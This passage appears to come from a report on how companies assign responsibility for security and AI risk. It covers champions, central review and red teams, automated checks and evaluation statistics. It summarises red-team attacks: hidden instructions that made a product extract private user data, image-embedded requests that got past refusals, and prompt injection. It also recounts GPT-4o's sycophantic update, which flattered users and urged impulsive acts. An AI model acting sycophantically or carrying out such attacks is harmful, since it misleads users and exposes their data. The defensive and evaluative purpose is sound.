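Developers with more support used considerably more security techniques, such as code review and penetration testing. But a scanner found no fewer problems in their apps, and slightly more problems with cryptography. The researchers suspect that experts and champions persuade teams to encrypt more data, which gives the scanner more encryption code to flag. The scanner cannot detect when an app should use encryption but doesn't.

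The cryptography result is weak in any case. It accounts for only about 3% of the variation between apps, and the researchers called it statistically significant after correcting for three tests. They ran 12, and the result would not have been significant if they had corrected for all of them.

The lack of any improvement does not show that champions are useless. The score mixes champions with professional experts. Only 42% of respondents worked in teams, so many developers without a champion were working alone, perhaps on simpler apps. Much of an app's code also comes from outside libraries, and the scanners could not separate flaws in those libraries from the developers' own mistakes. The study does show that security activity can increase without changing the number of measured flaws. This is a good reason for caution about the BSIMM figures, in which companies with more security people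 also carried out more activities.

Few companies are likely to have enough data of their own to show whether their champions work. Forrester found that only 7% of organizations use dedicated tools to measure whether champions reduce risk or change behavior. Many instead report the size of the network or attendance at its events.

### People who push for AI ethics

A company could appoint AI champions in the same way. Some of what they would need already exists at Microsoft, whose *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, that teams have addressed the risks of their AI systems. In a company with such a process, an AI champion could do much the same job as a Guardian at AWS and prepare the product for reviewers outside the team.

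Most of the people interviewed for the best account of this work, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), had no such process to rely on. The 25 interviewees were mainly current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Many belonged to specialist teams, so they were not champions as defined here. But like champions, they had no authority to order changes and had to persuade product teams to make them.

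Product teams were usually friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. An intern had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

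Champions who succeeded relied on tact and personal contacts. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another worker found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results to it. Getting involved early also helped, because the team could still change its design without missing a deadline. But the outcome depended on who happened to be in the team, and frequent reorganizations broke up these relationships; one intern had three managers in three months.

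Raising a concern could also harm a career. A worker called Dave in the study left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to launch. He would then have had to tell a team to "pull the plug" without protection or the seniority to make that decision. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

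The sample is small, even though Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, though those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to. The researchers made their observations in 2022, when far fewer companies used generative AI to communicate with customers. They did not measure whether anyone's efforts made a product less harmful.

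An AI champion would have advantages over the people Ali and colleagues interviewed. A champion already belongs to the product team, understands its system and does not need an invitation to its meetings. A champion would also be harder to overlook than a separate responsible AI team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms about such teams, and only one of the six who replied had heard of one at their company.

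But belonging to the team makes the champion more dependent on it. The manager whose launch the champion wants to delay may also decide on the champion's promotion. A specialist who reports to someone outside the team has some protection from that pressure.

AI champions also have more to argue about than security champions, because teams often have no agreed definition of correct behavior. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked him whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and he often had no answer. An AI champion may therefore have to win agreement on what counts as a failure before the team will discuss a delay.

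### Responsibility without authority

The main objection to champions is that a company can make them responsible for a problem they have no power to fix. By the test in *Who Can Say No?*, a champion who can only recommend a delay has no authority. Recommendations are easy to ignore, and Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

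Supporters of champions can reply that the role needs better support, not more power. Champions at the e-commerce company complained that they wanted more help from experts and managers, which fits that view. A company could give every champion proper training, protected time and a way to reach someone senior.

Training helps people find problems, and a champion who can explain a flaw clearly will win more arguments. But training does not help a champion who has won the argument and still cannot change the launch date. Dave knew enough to expect a serious problem, which was part of why his position was so stressful.

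Setting aside time for champions helps less than it appears to. Visma had already granted the 20% allowance, but some teams could not use it because other work came first. A manager who controls the task list can take back a champion's time without changing the official allowance.

An escalation route is the most promising of these remedies, provided that the person who receives the concern can stop a release and must respond. AWS meets the first condition through its compulsory review. Visma's central team listened to its champions but could not keep up with the issues they raised, and several of the workers in Ali and colleagues' study could find no senior manager willing to support them. Some of those workers wanted the authority to require changes before launch. A few worked at companies that required teams to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project and get a committee's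 approval for any use the assessment identified as sensitive, and they mostly liked this arrangement.

Both AWS and the companies with committees leave the decision to somebody other than the champion. They close the gap between responsibility and authority partly by making the champion responsible for noticing and reporting problems, but not for the release. This seems fairer than giving a developer with a few hours a month sole responsibility for stopping a product. But the arrangement depends on people outside the team, so a company that appoints champions to avoid paying for those people will probably be disappointed. AWS suggests that assigning security engineers directly to product teams can work better where reporting lines and accountability are a major concern.

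A company could also give champions the right to hold an update for, say, two working days, during which the executive sponsor must either order a fix or accept the risk in writing. If the champion at the retailer discovered, the day before an update, that the assistant promises refunds on opened goods, she could hold the update without first persuading her own manager, and the sponsor could not later claim ignorance. Some holds would be mistakes, but a two-day delay to a refund assistant does little harm, because the retailer can keep the old version running or send questions about late returns to its support desk.

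## Central teams that review and test before release

A champion who finds a serious problem needs someone outside the product team who can delay the release. In many companies, a central team has this role. It reviews AI systems before launch and sometimes tests them by trying to make them fail. The team can only examine systems it knows about, so a company needs a rule for which projects to send it.

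### Referral and ranking by risk

At Microsoft, a short questionnaire does much of the sorting. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees planning to release a generative AI product answer a few factual questions about it. Their answers determine which requirements the product has to meet. A project also goes to specialists for a "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

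- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, for example through camera systems in public places that discourage people from assembling

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, along with more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. The Sensitive Use program has handled about 1,900 cases since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some independence.

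The retailer's refund assistant would probably get only the ordinary review, because a false promise about a coffee machine meets none of the three conditions. That seems reasonable, since specialists should spend more time on a system that decides who sees a doctor. But a team that ranks projects by how much harm one failure could do may overlook a small failure that affects thousands of customers.

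The ranking also relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. The retailer's product team could truthfully answer that its assistant cannot issue a refund, and nobody would learn that the assistant can still promise one. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch projects with the wrong requirements.

Even a project with the right ranking can reach reviewers too late. In *DASP*, a study of why developers adopt security practices, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) observe that developers typically leave security until the last stages of a project. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI staff often have to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams or model developers, which in some studies left time for only superficial checks for bias. If a reviewer first saw the refund assistant two days before launch, she could ask for a warning message or a guardrail,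 but she would be unlikely to get the team to rebuild it so that it looked up the purchase date before answering.

Reviewers are also scarce, as the BSIMM staffing figures showed for security. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews over a partly overlapping year, so the red team ran about one operation for every 25 products or features reviewed. The ratio is rough because one operation can cover several products, but most products evidently launch without red team testing. Microsoft reserves that testing for new kinds of technology and for systems that could do the most damage.

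### What the reviewers test

Product teams at Microsoft assess their own systems first. Central staff then add benchmarks and red teaming for the riskier ones. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, which makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure kinds of harm already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, and Bullwinkel and colleagues value it for finding harms that nobody has listed yet.

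The red team starts with possible real-world damage. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to how someone could cause that damage. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarize patient records, and the second use needs more careful testing. For the refund assistant, a tester might start with a customer who buys a replacement machine because she expects her money back, then try questions about opened boxes, late returns and gifts.

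The testers attack the whole product, including its databases, filters and permissions. In one operation, they found an attack that testing the model alone would have missed. They wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of the product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

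Testers also repeat their prompts, since the answers vary. To check an image generator for gender bias, the red team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labeled the people in them by hand. The team has also built a tool, PyRIT, that writes variations on a prompt and uses other models to score the results. Scoring by models works well for spotting hate speech but less well in specialized fields such as medicine, where the team relies on experts.

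### Problems that central testers found

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when testers put the same instructions in an image.

Another operation found an old-fashioned security flaw in a video-processing application, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, this is the only one that ends with a repair, and the one that an ordinary security team would have been most likely to find.

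These cases are good evidence that red teams find real problems before attackers or customers do, but they don't show how often. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose which cases to publish, and they count the products they tested but not the failures they found or the share that product teams fixed. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed earlier industry cases and research and found little agreement about what red teaming means. They considered it potentially valuable, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Consistent with that warning, Microsoft's red team says that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

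Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of the tool in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using records from about 38,500 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

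At the alert level the researchers examined, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the tool when the researchers tested it, but a hospital could run the same comparison on its old records before showing doctors any alerts.

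Epic has since revised the tool, so these figures describe an older version. A 2024 study from the same university found that much of that version's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had already begun to suspect an infection. When the researchers counted only earlier predictions, the tool did little better than chance. Someone who knows how a ward works is more likely to think of testing the earlier predictions separately than someone who knows only the model.

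Many hospitals still don't check the predictive models they use. A national survey published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, based on responses from 2023, found that about 65% of American hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests, which suggests that others don't partly because they lack reviewers.

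### The authority to block

A reviewer who finds a problem can refuse the release or approve it on conditions. Banks have long experience with both, because they use mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. In guidance issued in 2011, American bank regulators told banks to have models validated by people who had not built them and did not stand to gain from their approval. The regulators called the aim "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Without influence, validators can identify problems but fail to get them fixed.

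In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's central model review unit approved a new model for measuring the risk of trades in the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office had pressed for a quick decision, and the reviewers approved the model with a list of improvements to make later, which the office did not finish. The bank's own inquiry in 2013 found that the model depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made market swings look half as large as they were. The office lost about $6 billion that year. The model was only one of many causes, but the case is a warning that conditional approval has little force unless somebody checks that the team has met the conditions.

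OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a more recent case, and the problem was purely behavioral. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

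The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried the update on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests in the release process measured it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

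OpenAI chose to launch, and the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite a few testers' vague unease, since a company that held back every update on those grounds would release very little. But the good user ratings were weaker evidence for release than they looked. OpenAI had partly trained the update to win users' approval, then judged it partly by whether users approved. A sycophantic model would also get good ratings, so they could not settle whether the testers were right.

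The testers also had no rule that let their concerns block a launch. The tests that could block one mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress. Testers could say they disliked the model's personality, but others decided how much weight to give their comments. *Who Can Say No?* calls for a named owner, but OpenAI writes only that "we" made the decision.

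Since then, OpenAI has said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch a repeat of this failure. The promise about testers' judgment matters more, because the next failure will probably be one that nobody has written a test for. That promise will be hard to keep when users love an update that the testers distrust.

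### Fixing the list and keeping the habits

A central team that reports a flaw hopes the product team will fix it and avoid similar ones in future. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reports a year-long study of whether one software team did both. The team had 37 members in seven groups on three continents and was building a web dashboard for business data. Outside consultants spent two months attacking the product and entered 56 vulnerabilities in the team's bug tracker, 24 of them critical. They then ran a three-day workshop for 23 team members.

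The team fixed about 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop and about 77% in the two months after it. The researchers could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the increase. The remaining fixes took more than four months.

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 team members. Many said they were more aware of security but could not point to a specific change in how they worked. One group had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as considering whether a feature might create new vulnerabilities. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security. One developer answered, "Good question. All of us [are responsible], or not?"

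The vulnerabilities got attention because they were in the bug tracker and managers wanted to bring the number down, but preventing new ones was not on any list. Managers thought trained, self-organizing teams would take care of prevention, while developers waited for someone above them to require it. The developers got no extra time for security and expected no credit for it. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said.

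*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) appears to give a fuller account of the same fieldwork. The researchers found that the developers dealt with the vulnerabilities as part of a routine for stabilizing the product and carried on building features as before. The developers agreed that something needed to change but defended the way of working that prevented change.

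This was one team, and the consultants left after the workshop. A permanent central team may have more lasting influence because it can return at the next release and ask the same questions. It can also turn its findings into repeatable tests, as Microsoft's RAMPART system does with red-team findings, according to SecurityBrief US. At the retailer, such a test would catch the coffee-machine promise if it returned, but it would not make anyone think about promises on delivery dates or warranties. The dashboard team failed to draw this kind of wider lesson.

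### From advocates to formal roles

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies shows how companies came to have people who do this work for AI. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies with evidence from people working in industry. The collection begins with two papers from 2019, includes 49 from 2024, and ends in August 2025.

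In the earlier studies, responsible AI work usually depended on individual advocates. Developers came across biased results "by happenstance" or began an informal check after talking with a colleague. Companies often reacted only after someone outside complained. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, with set procedures for testing fairness and boards that oversee the work. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting AI systems.

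Most of this comparison is between different people in different studies. Later researchers could recruit staff with formal responsible AI jobs because those jobs existed by then, and such staff would naturally describe formal procedures. One study avoids this problem, at least for attitudes, because the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

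The new roles have not brought equal standing. Deng and colleagues found complaints about low priority in more than 120 of the papers, from the earliest to the most recent. They also counted more than 120 papers reporting that practitioners lack expertise or training. Responsible AI workers described burnout from covering jobs beyond their own, and many feared that their reviews were becoming box-checking. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies because they were fighting to survive.

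The three-quarters figure is a share of papers, not of companies. Several papers may describe the same few technology firms, and frustrated employees may be more eager than others to give interviews. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. The review included only two controlled experiments, so it cannot establish whether companies with formal roles release safer systems than companies that rely on advocates.

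Some arguments for more support seem to work. Practitioners told researchers that managers listened when a regulation required the work or when customers asked for it. Appeals to long-term profit and reputation also helped, though according to several studies such appeals tend to produce publicity more than real change. A central reviewer at the retailer might get further by citing the fines for misleading customers than by appealing to fairness.

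### Teams that companies moved, split or expanded

Because of its cut-off date, the review does not cover several 2026 reorganizations at companies that both train and deploy AI models.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The next month, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

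Both accounts say that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff. This may put more expertise into each assessment, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The danger lies in risks that span subjects, such as a model using hacking skills to obtain biological data. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. By OpenAI's description, Jain would have to assemble that view.

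Google has moved its reviewers further from the people who build its models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, for the global affairs organization. Some employees worried that being closer to lobbying and public policy would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The move may make it easier for reviewers to criticize the laboratory's work, since they would no longer report to its managers. But the team could lose early access to models, and its new managers have their own reasons to avoid embarrassing findings.

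Microsoft has expanded its red team and, in 2025, started a program to advise teams on new capabilities, such as AI memory, before formal policies cover them. A council of senior executives, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the work. Reviewers can therefore raise concerns with people who can stop a release, though Scott is also executive vice president of AI and presumably wants the products to ship.

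## Automated checks in developers' own tools

A central team may review a product once before launch, but developers can change it several times a day, and automated checks can examine every change. A developer usually submits each change for a colleague to review. A server also runs a set of tools on the new code and posts any problems as comments beside the relevant lines. Some checks are only advisory, while others block the change from being merged into the shared code until the developer has dealt with the problem.

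Who takes responsibility for a finding depends largely on who sees it and when. During review, it reaches the person who wrote the line, who still remembers why she wrote it and can fix it without asking anyone. If the same finding appears on a list a month later, someone has to work out who should fix it.

### The same warnings at two different times

Facebook tried two ways of using Infer, a *static analysis* tool, which examines code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the Infer team first ran the tool every night on the whole Android app, reviewed the results by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then ran the same analysis on each change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the reported issues. The false alarm rate,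 which the team estimated at under 20%, was the same in both cases. When Facebook released Infer to the public, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%.

The developers explained that they had to drop their current task and recall an earlier one to deal with a report about old code, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. They added that the nightly reports often went to the wrong person, because whoever caused a problem might have changed teams or left the company.

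Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The nightly list covered code that had already passed testing and been in use, while the review comments covered only problems that a change had just introduced. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which Google's developers considered 74% of the issues caught while compiling new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Facebook's first attempt also involved very few issues. Even so, the gap is so large that a company choosing between a nightly list and a review comment should choose the comment.

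Facebook's results for severe security flaws are the strongest evidence for these checks. Its Zoncolan tool traces data from untrusted sources, such as text a user types, to sensitive parts of the company's code. Facebook credits it with detecting 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. In one six-month period, Zoncolan caught 211 severe issues during code review and 122 in code developers had already merged.

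Zoncolan sends each finding to whoever can best judge it. If a type of finding is nearly always right, the tool comments directly on the developer's change. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change and help the developer rewrite it. The rest go on a list for security engineers to search during their own reviews. Developers therefore fix the flaws without having to sort through every doubtful warning.

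The 43.3% is a share of the bugs Facebook knows about. Facebook counted only about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have reported and didn't. But it could count a bug as missed only if someone found it another way and Zoncolan already had a rule for that kind of bug.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Google failed three times with FindBugs, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java code. In 2006 it put the results of a nightly run on a dashboard, which few developers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of the warnings reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing.

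Google then posted the warnings in code review. This also failed, although Facebook later succeeded with the same approach using Infer. False alarms made Google's developers distrust the tool and ignore its findings, so showing them to the right person at the right time was not enough. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so members of the same team saw different results.

In Tricorder, Google's later system, any warning that a developer does not act on counts as an "effective false positive", even if it is correct. Developers complained about one check roughly once a week, although it was right every time. The check's owners rewrote its message to explain the problem better, and the complaints stopped.

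Reviewers using Tricorder can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each finding. If the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10% for a check, the Tricorder team turns that check off until its owners improve it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. The 10% limit began as a somewhat arbitrary choice, but it gives a check's owners a reason to avoid wasting people's time.

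Google sets a higher standard for checks that stop code from compiling. They must never stop correct code, and the team responsible for a check fixes every existing instance of the problem before turning it on. Google made these checks produce errors instead of warnings because its developers ignored compiler warnings. Facebook tolerates more false alarms from security checks because a missed flaw could expose people's data. This is practical because an on-call engineer examines the doubtful alarms.

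Findings that arrive after a merge, including important warnings, are easier to miss. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that these findings usually reach engineers as tasks, and that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting.

Some flaws never produce a warning because nobody can write a rule for them. Zoncolan's developers started with a list of past severe bugs and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. Safer defaults in Facebook's programming language and frameworks had since made most of them impossible. For each new kind of flaw, the team still has to decide whether static analysis can detect it. Such a tool might detect that a customer's text can reach the retailer's payment system unchecked, but it would miss a program that accepts returns for 45 days when the policy allows 30, because nothing about the number 45 is unsafe.

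### Developers run the tools, but who decides?

When a check moves into developers' tools, the company still has to decide who can choose the tool, dismiss a finding or accept a risk. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* examines disagreements over these decisions in 48 recorded industry talks and panels. In DevSecOps, development, security and operations staff share responsibility for security while releasing software quickly.

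The speakers disagreed about which security tasks belonged to developers and which to specialists. Industry surveys discussed in one talk found no consensus on who was mainly responsible for security testing. One speaker said security teams still chose the tools and decided when to allow exceptions. The same speaker had often heard security staff object to letting developers dismiss findings or accept risks, for fear that the developers would decide wrongly. Developers could resist tools they had no say in choosing, and many lacked the training to judge how serious a finding was.

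This is good evidence that the dispute exists but not that it is common. Only two of the 48 talks supported the finding that ownership had stayed with security teams, and most of the speakers worked for consultancies or companies that make testing tools.

Both groups have reasonable worries. A developer with a deadline has a motive to call a finding a false alarm. But if a specialist has to approve every exception for 17 teams, as at the retailer with the median BSIMM staffing, developers will spend much of their time waiting. A sensible compromise is to let developers dismiss minor findings and require a second person to approve exceptions for severe ones. The company has to name that person, or nobody will be clearly responsible for the problems developers dismiss.

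### Running an evaluation when an AI system changes

A company can apply the same method to an AI system by storing the system's instructions, model version and tool permissions alongside its code. When someone edits any of these, the server runs an evaluation and posts the result in the review.

A change to the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, can affect answers that the person making the change didn't have in mind. At the retailer, a new sentence about being generous with gift returns might also make the assistant more lenient about late returns. A new model version may respond differently to the old instructions. A new permission can make an existing mistake much more harmful. If the assistant wrongly promises refunds, it could start paying them once it has access to the payment system, so the evaluation for that change should also check that the assistant cannot pay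 a refund without the required approval.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of supplier updates with an invented smart-home assistant. The assistant turns on the lights when a user says it is too dark to read, but after an unannounced update it sometimes just asks whether the user would like a lamp on. The developer has no automated test that would detect the change.

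An evaluation that runs only when staff edit something would not run after such an update. The retailer should ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, if the supplier offers that. It should also run the evaluation on a schedule. It still needs to monitor real conversations, since customers will ask questions the test doesn't include.

### Testing the refund promise

Suppose an engineer at the retailer edits the assistant's instructions. The product team has already written 300 questions about returns that the policy doesn't allow, with different products, dates and reasons. The server then sends each question to the whole assistant, including the policy pages it consults, and records whether the answer promises a refund. A separate set of questions covers customers who are entitled to a refund, such as those whose machines arrived broken, so that an assistant that refuses everybody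 doesn't pass.

Staff could read 300 answers before a launch but not after every edit, so another model does the first round of scoring. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, a model judges whether a job-search assistant's answer names the right company and no other, and the answer passes if it scores at least 0.7. That threshold applies to each answer separately, so the retailer also has to decide how many of the 300 may fail before the server blocks the edit.

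The earlier estimate of about 300 tests assumes a 1% failure rate, at which the chance that *n* answers contain no false promise is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% once *n* passes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), which is just over 298, so the retailer needs 299 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the retailer would need nearly 3,000 runs. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but after 50 it can only say that the rate is probably below 6%.

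The choice of threshold makes a large difference to which assistants pass:

| True rate of false promises | Passes 50 runs with no failures | Passes 300 runs with no failures | Passes 300 runs with up to three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 65% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 5% | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A test that allows three failures in 300 does not reliably enforce a 1% limit, because an assistant that fails 2% of the time would still pass 15% of the time. Allowing no failures almost always catches that assistant, but it also blocks about a quarter of edits to an assistant that makes only one false promise in 1,000 answers. Developers may respond by rerunning the test until it passes. An assistant with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing the no-failures test within ten attempts, so the retailer should count every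 run.

The judge makes mistakes too. If it wrongly fails one correct answer in 100 and the retailer allows no failures, the test will block about 95% of edits to a perfect assistant. Google's experience suggests that developers would soon stop taking such a test seriously. A person should read the failed answers before a block becomes final, and also check a sample of the passes.

Showing that an edit has made the assistant better takes more runs. Kaur calculates that a test needs 458 runs without a failure before the result favors a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by ten to one. If a retailer tests 300 answers before and after an edit and failures fall from two to one, the retailer has learned almost nothing about whether the edit helped.

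All of these figures hold only if the runs are independent and the questions resemble what customers ask. Asking about the same coffee machine 300 times gives a good estimate for that question but no information about questions on gifts, which the assistant might get wrong every time.

Speed also matters, because a result that arrives after the review has ended loses the advantage Facebook found. If the retailer tests 20 rules with 300 questions each, the assistant has to produce 6,000 answers. Producing them one at a time takes nearly seven hours at four seconds each, but running 30 at once cuts that to about 13 minutes. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish in 15 to 20 minutes. A retailer with less computing power could run a small test on every edit and the full test before release, as long as nobody treats passing the small test as evidence that a 1% failure is gone.

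Even thousands of runs may not be enough to measure the rate of a very rare failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no instance of the failure being studied, which left its rate unknown. The paper's method is to alter the model so that the failure becomes common, measure the rate in the altered model and use it to estimate the original rate. A company that rents a model usually can't alter it in this way.

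Small differences between low failure rates can still matter. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% for two models on the same type of math problem. Both models would probably pass a 300-question test, but over a million answers they would make about 250 and 610 mistakes.

### How often developers test agents

Developers of open-source agents test ordinary code much more often than they test how the AI behaves. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each project had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The researchers found these kinds of tests:

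| Kind of test in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests using hostile instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The last row includes tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to follow. Controls were much more common than tests of this kind. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorization. But developers may require approval when a user types a request and forget to require it when the same request arrives by another route. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend tests that fail if someone removes a required control.

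The figures describe what was in the projects' files and don't measure whether it worked. A project could count towards the 49.7% if it contained an evaluation that someone ran only once, so the share that run evaluations on every change may be much lower. The researchers didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed on the classifications. The sample contains many coding agents and no closed company systems, and a retailer's support assistant could receive better or worse testing than any of the projects studied.

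Hasan and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 test functions (small programs that each check one thing) from 39 frameworks for building agents, and about 111,000 from 439 applications built with such frameworks. They read a sample of 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. Only about 1% tested prompts and about 5% tested the model, whereas model tests made up 24–30% of tests in earlier machine-learning software. Tests of tools and similar supporting code made up 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests.

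The 1% figure is based on only a handful of tests in each sample, and it may understate how much developers test prompts. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python files whose names began with "test_", so they would have missed evaluations stored elsewhere. They also counted a function that puts hundreds of questions to a model the same as one that checks a date format. These counting rules may help explain why Dai and colleagues found some kind of evaluation in half of their projects. Still, both studies suggest that developers mostly test the parts they already know how to test.

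Even those tests have gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the *harness*, the ordinary software around a model that passes it information and acts on its output. In ten widely used agents, existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output, with averages for individual agents ranging from 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught about a third of them.

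The harness can turn a model's correct decision into a wrong action. The retailer's model might correctly classify a return as "not eligible", but faulty code might look for the word "eligible" and approve it. A developer can test for this by feeding the code a fixed answer, without running the model. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates such tests, and it found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. However, it detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, while the best competing tool detected two.

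### Who writes the test?

Engineers can automate a refund test, but they shouldn't have to decide what the refund policy means. If nobody has said whether the assistant may offer store credit on day 31, the engineer writing the test has to guess. The server will then check every later edit against that guess, and colleagues may reasonably assume that someone with authority approved it.

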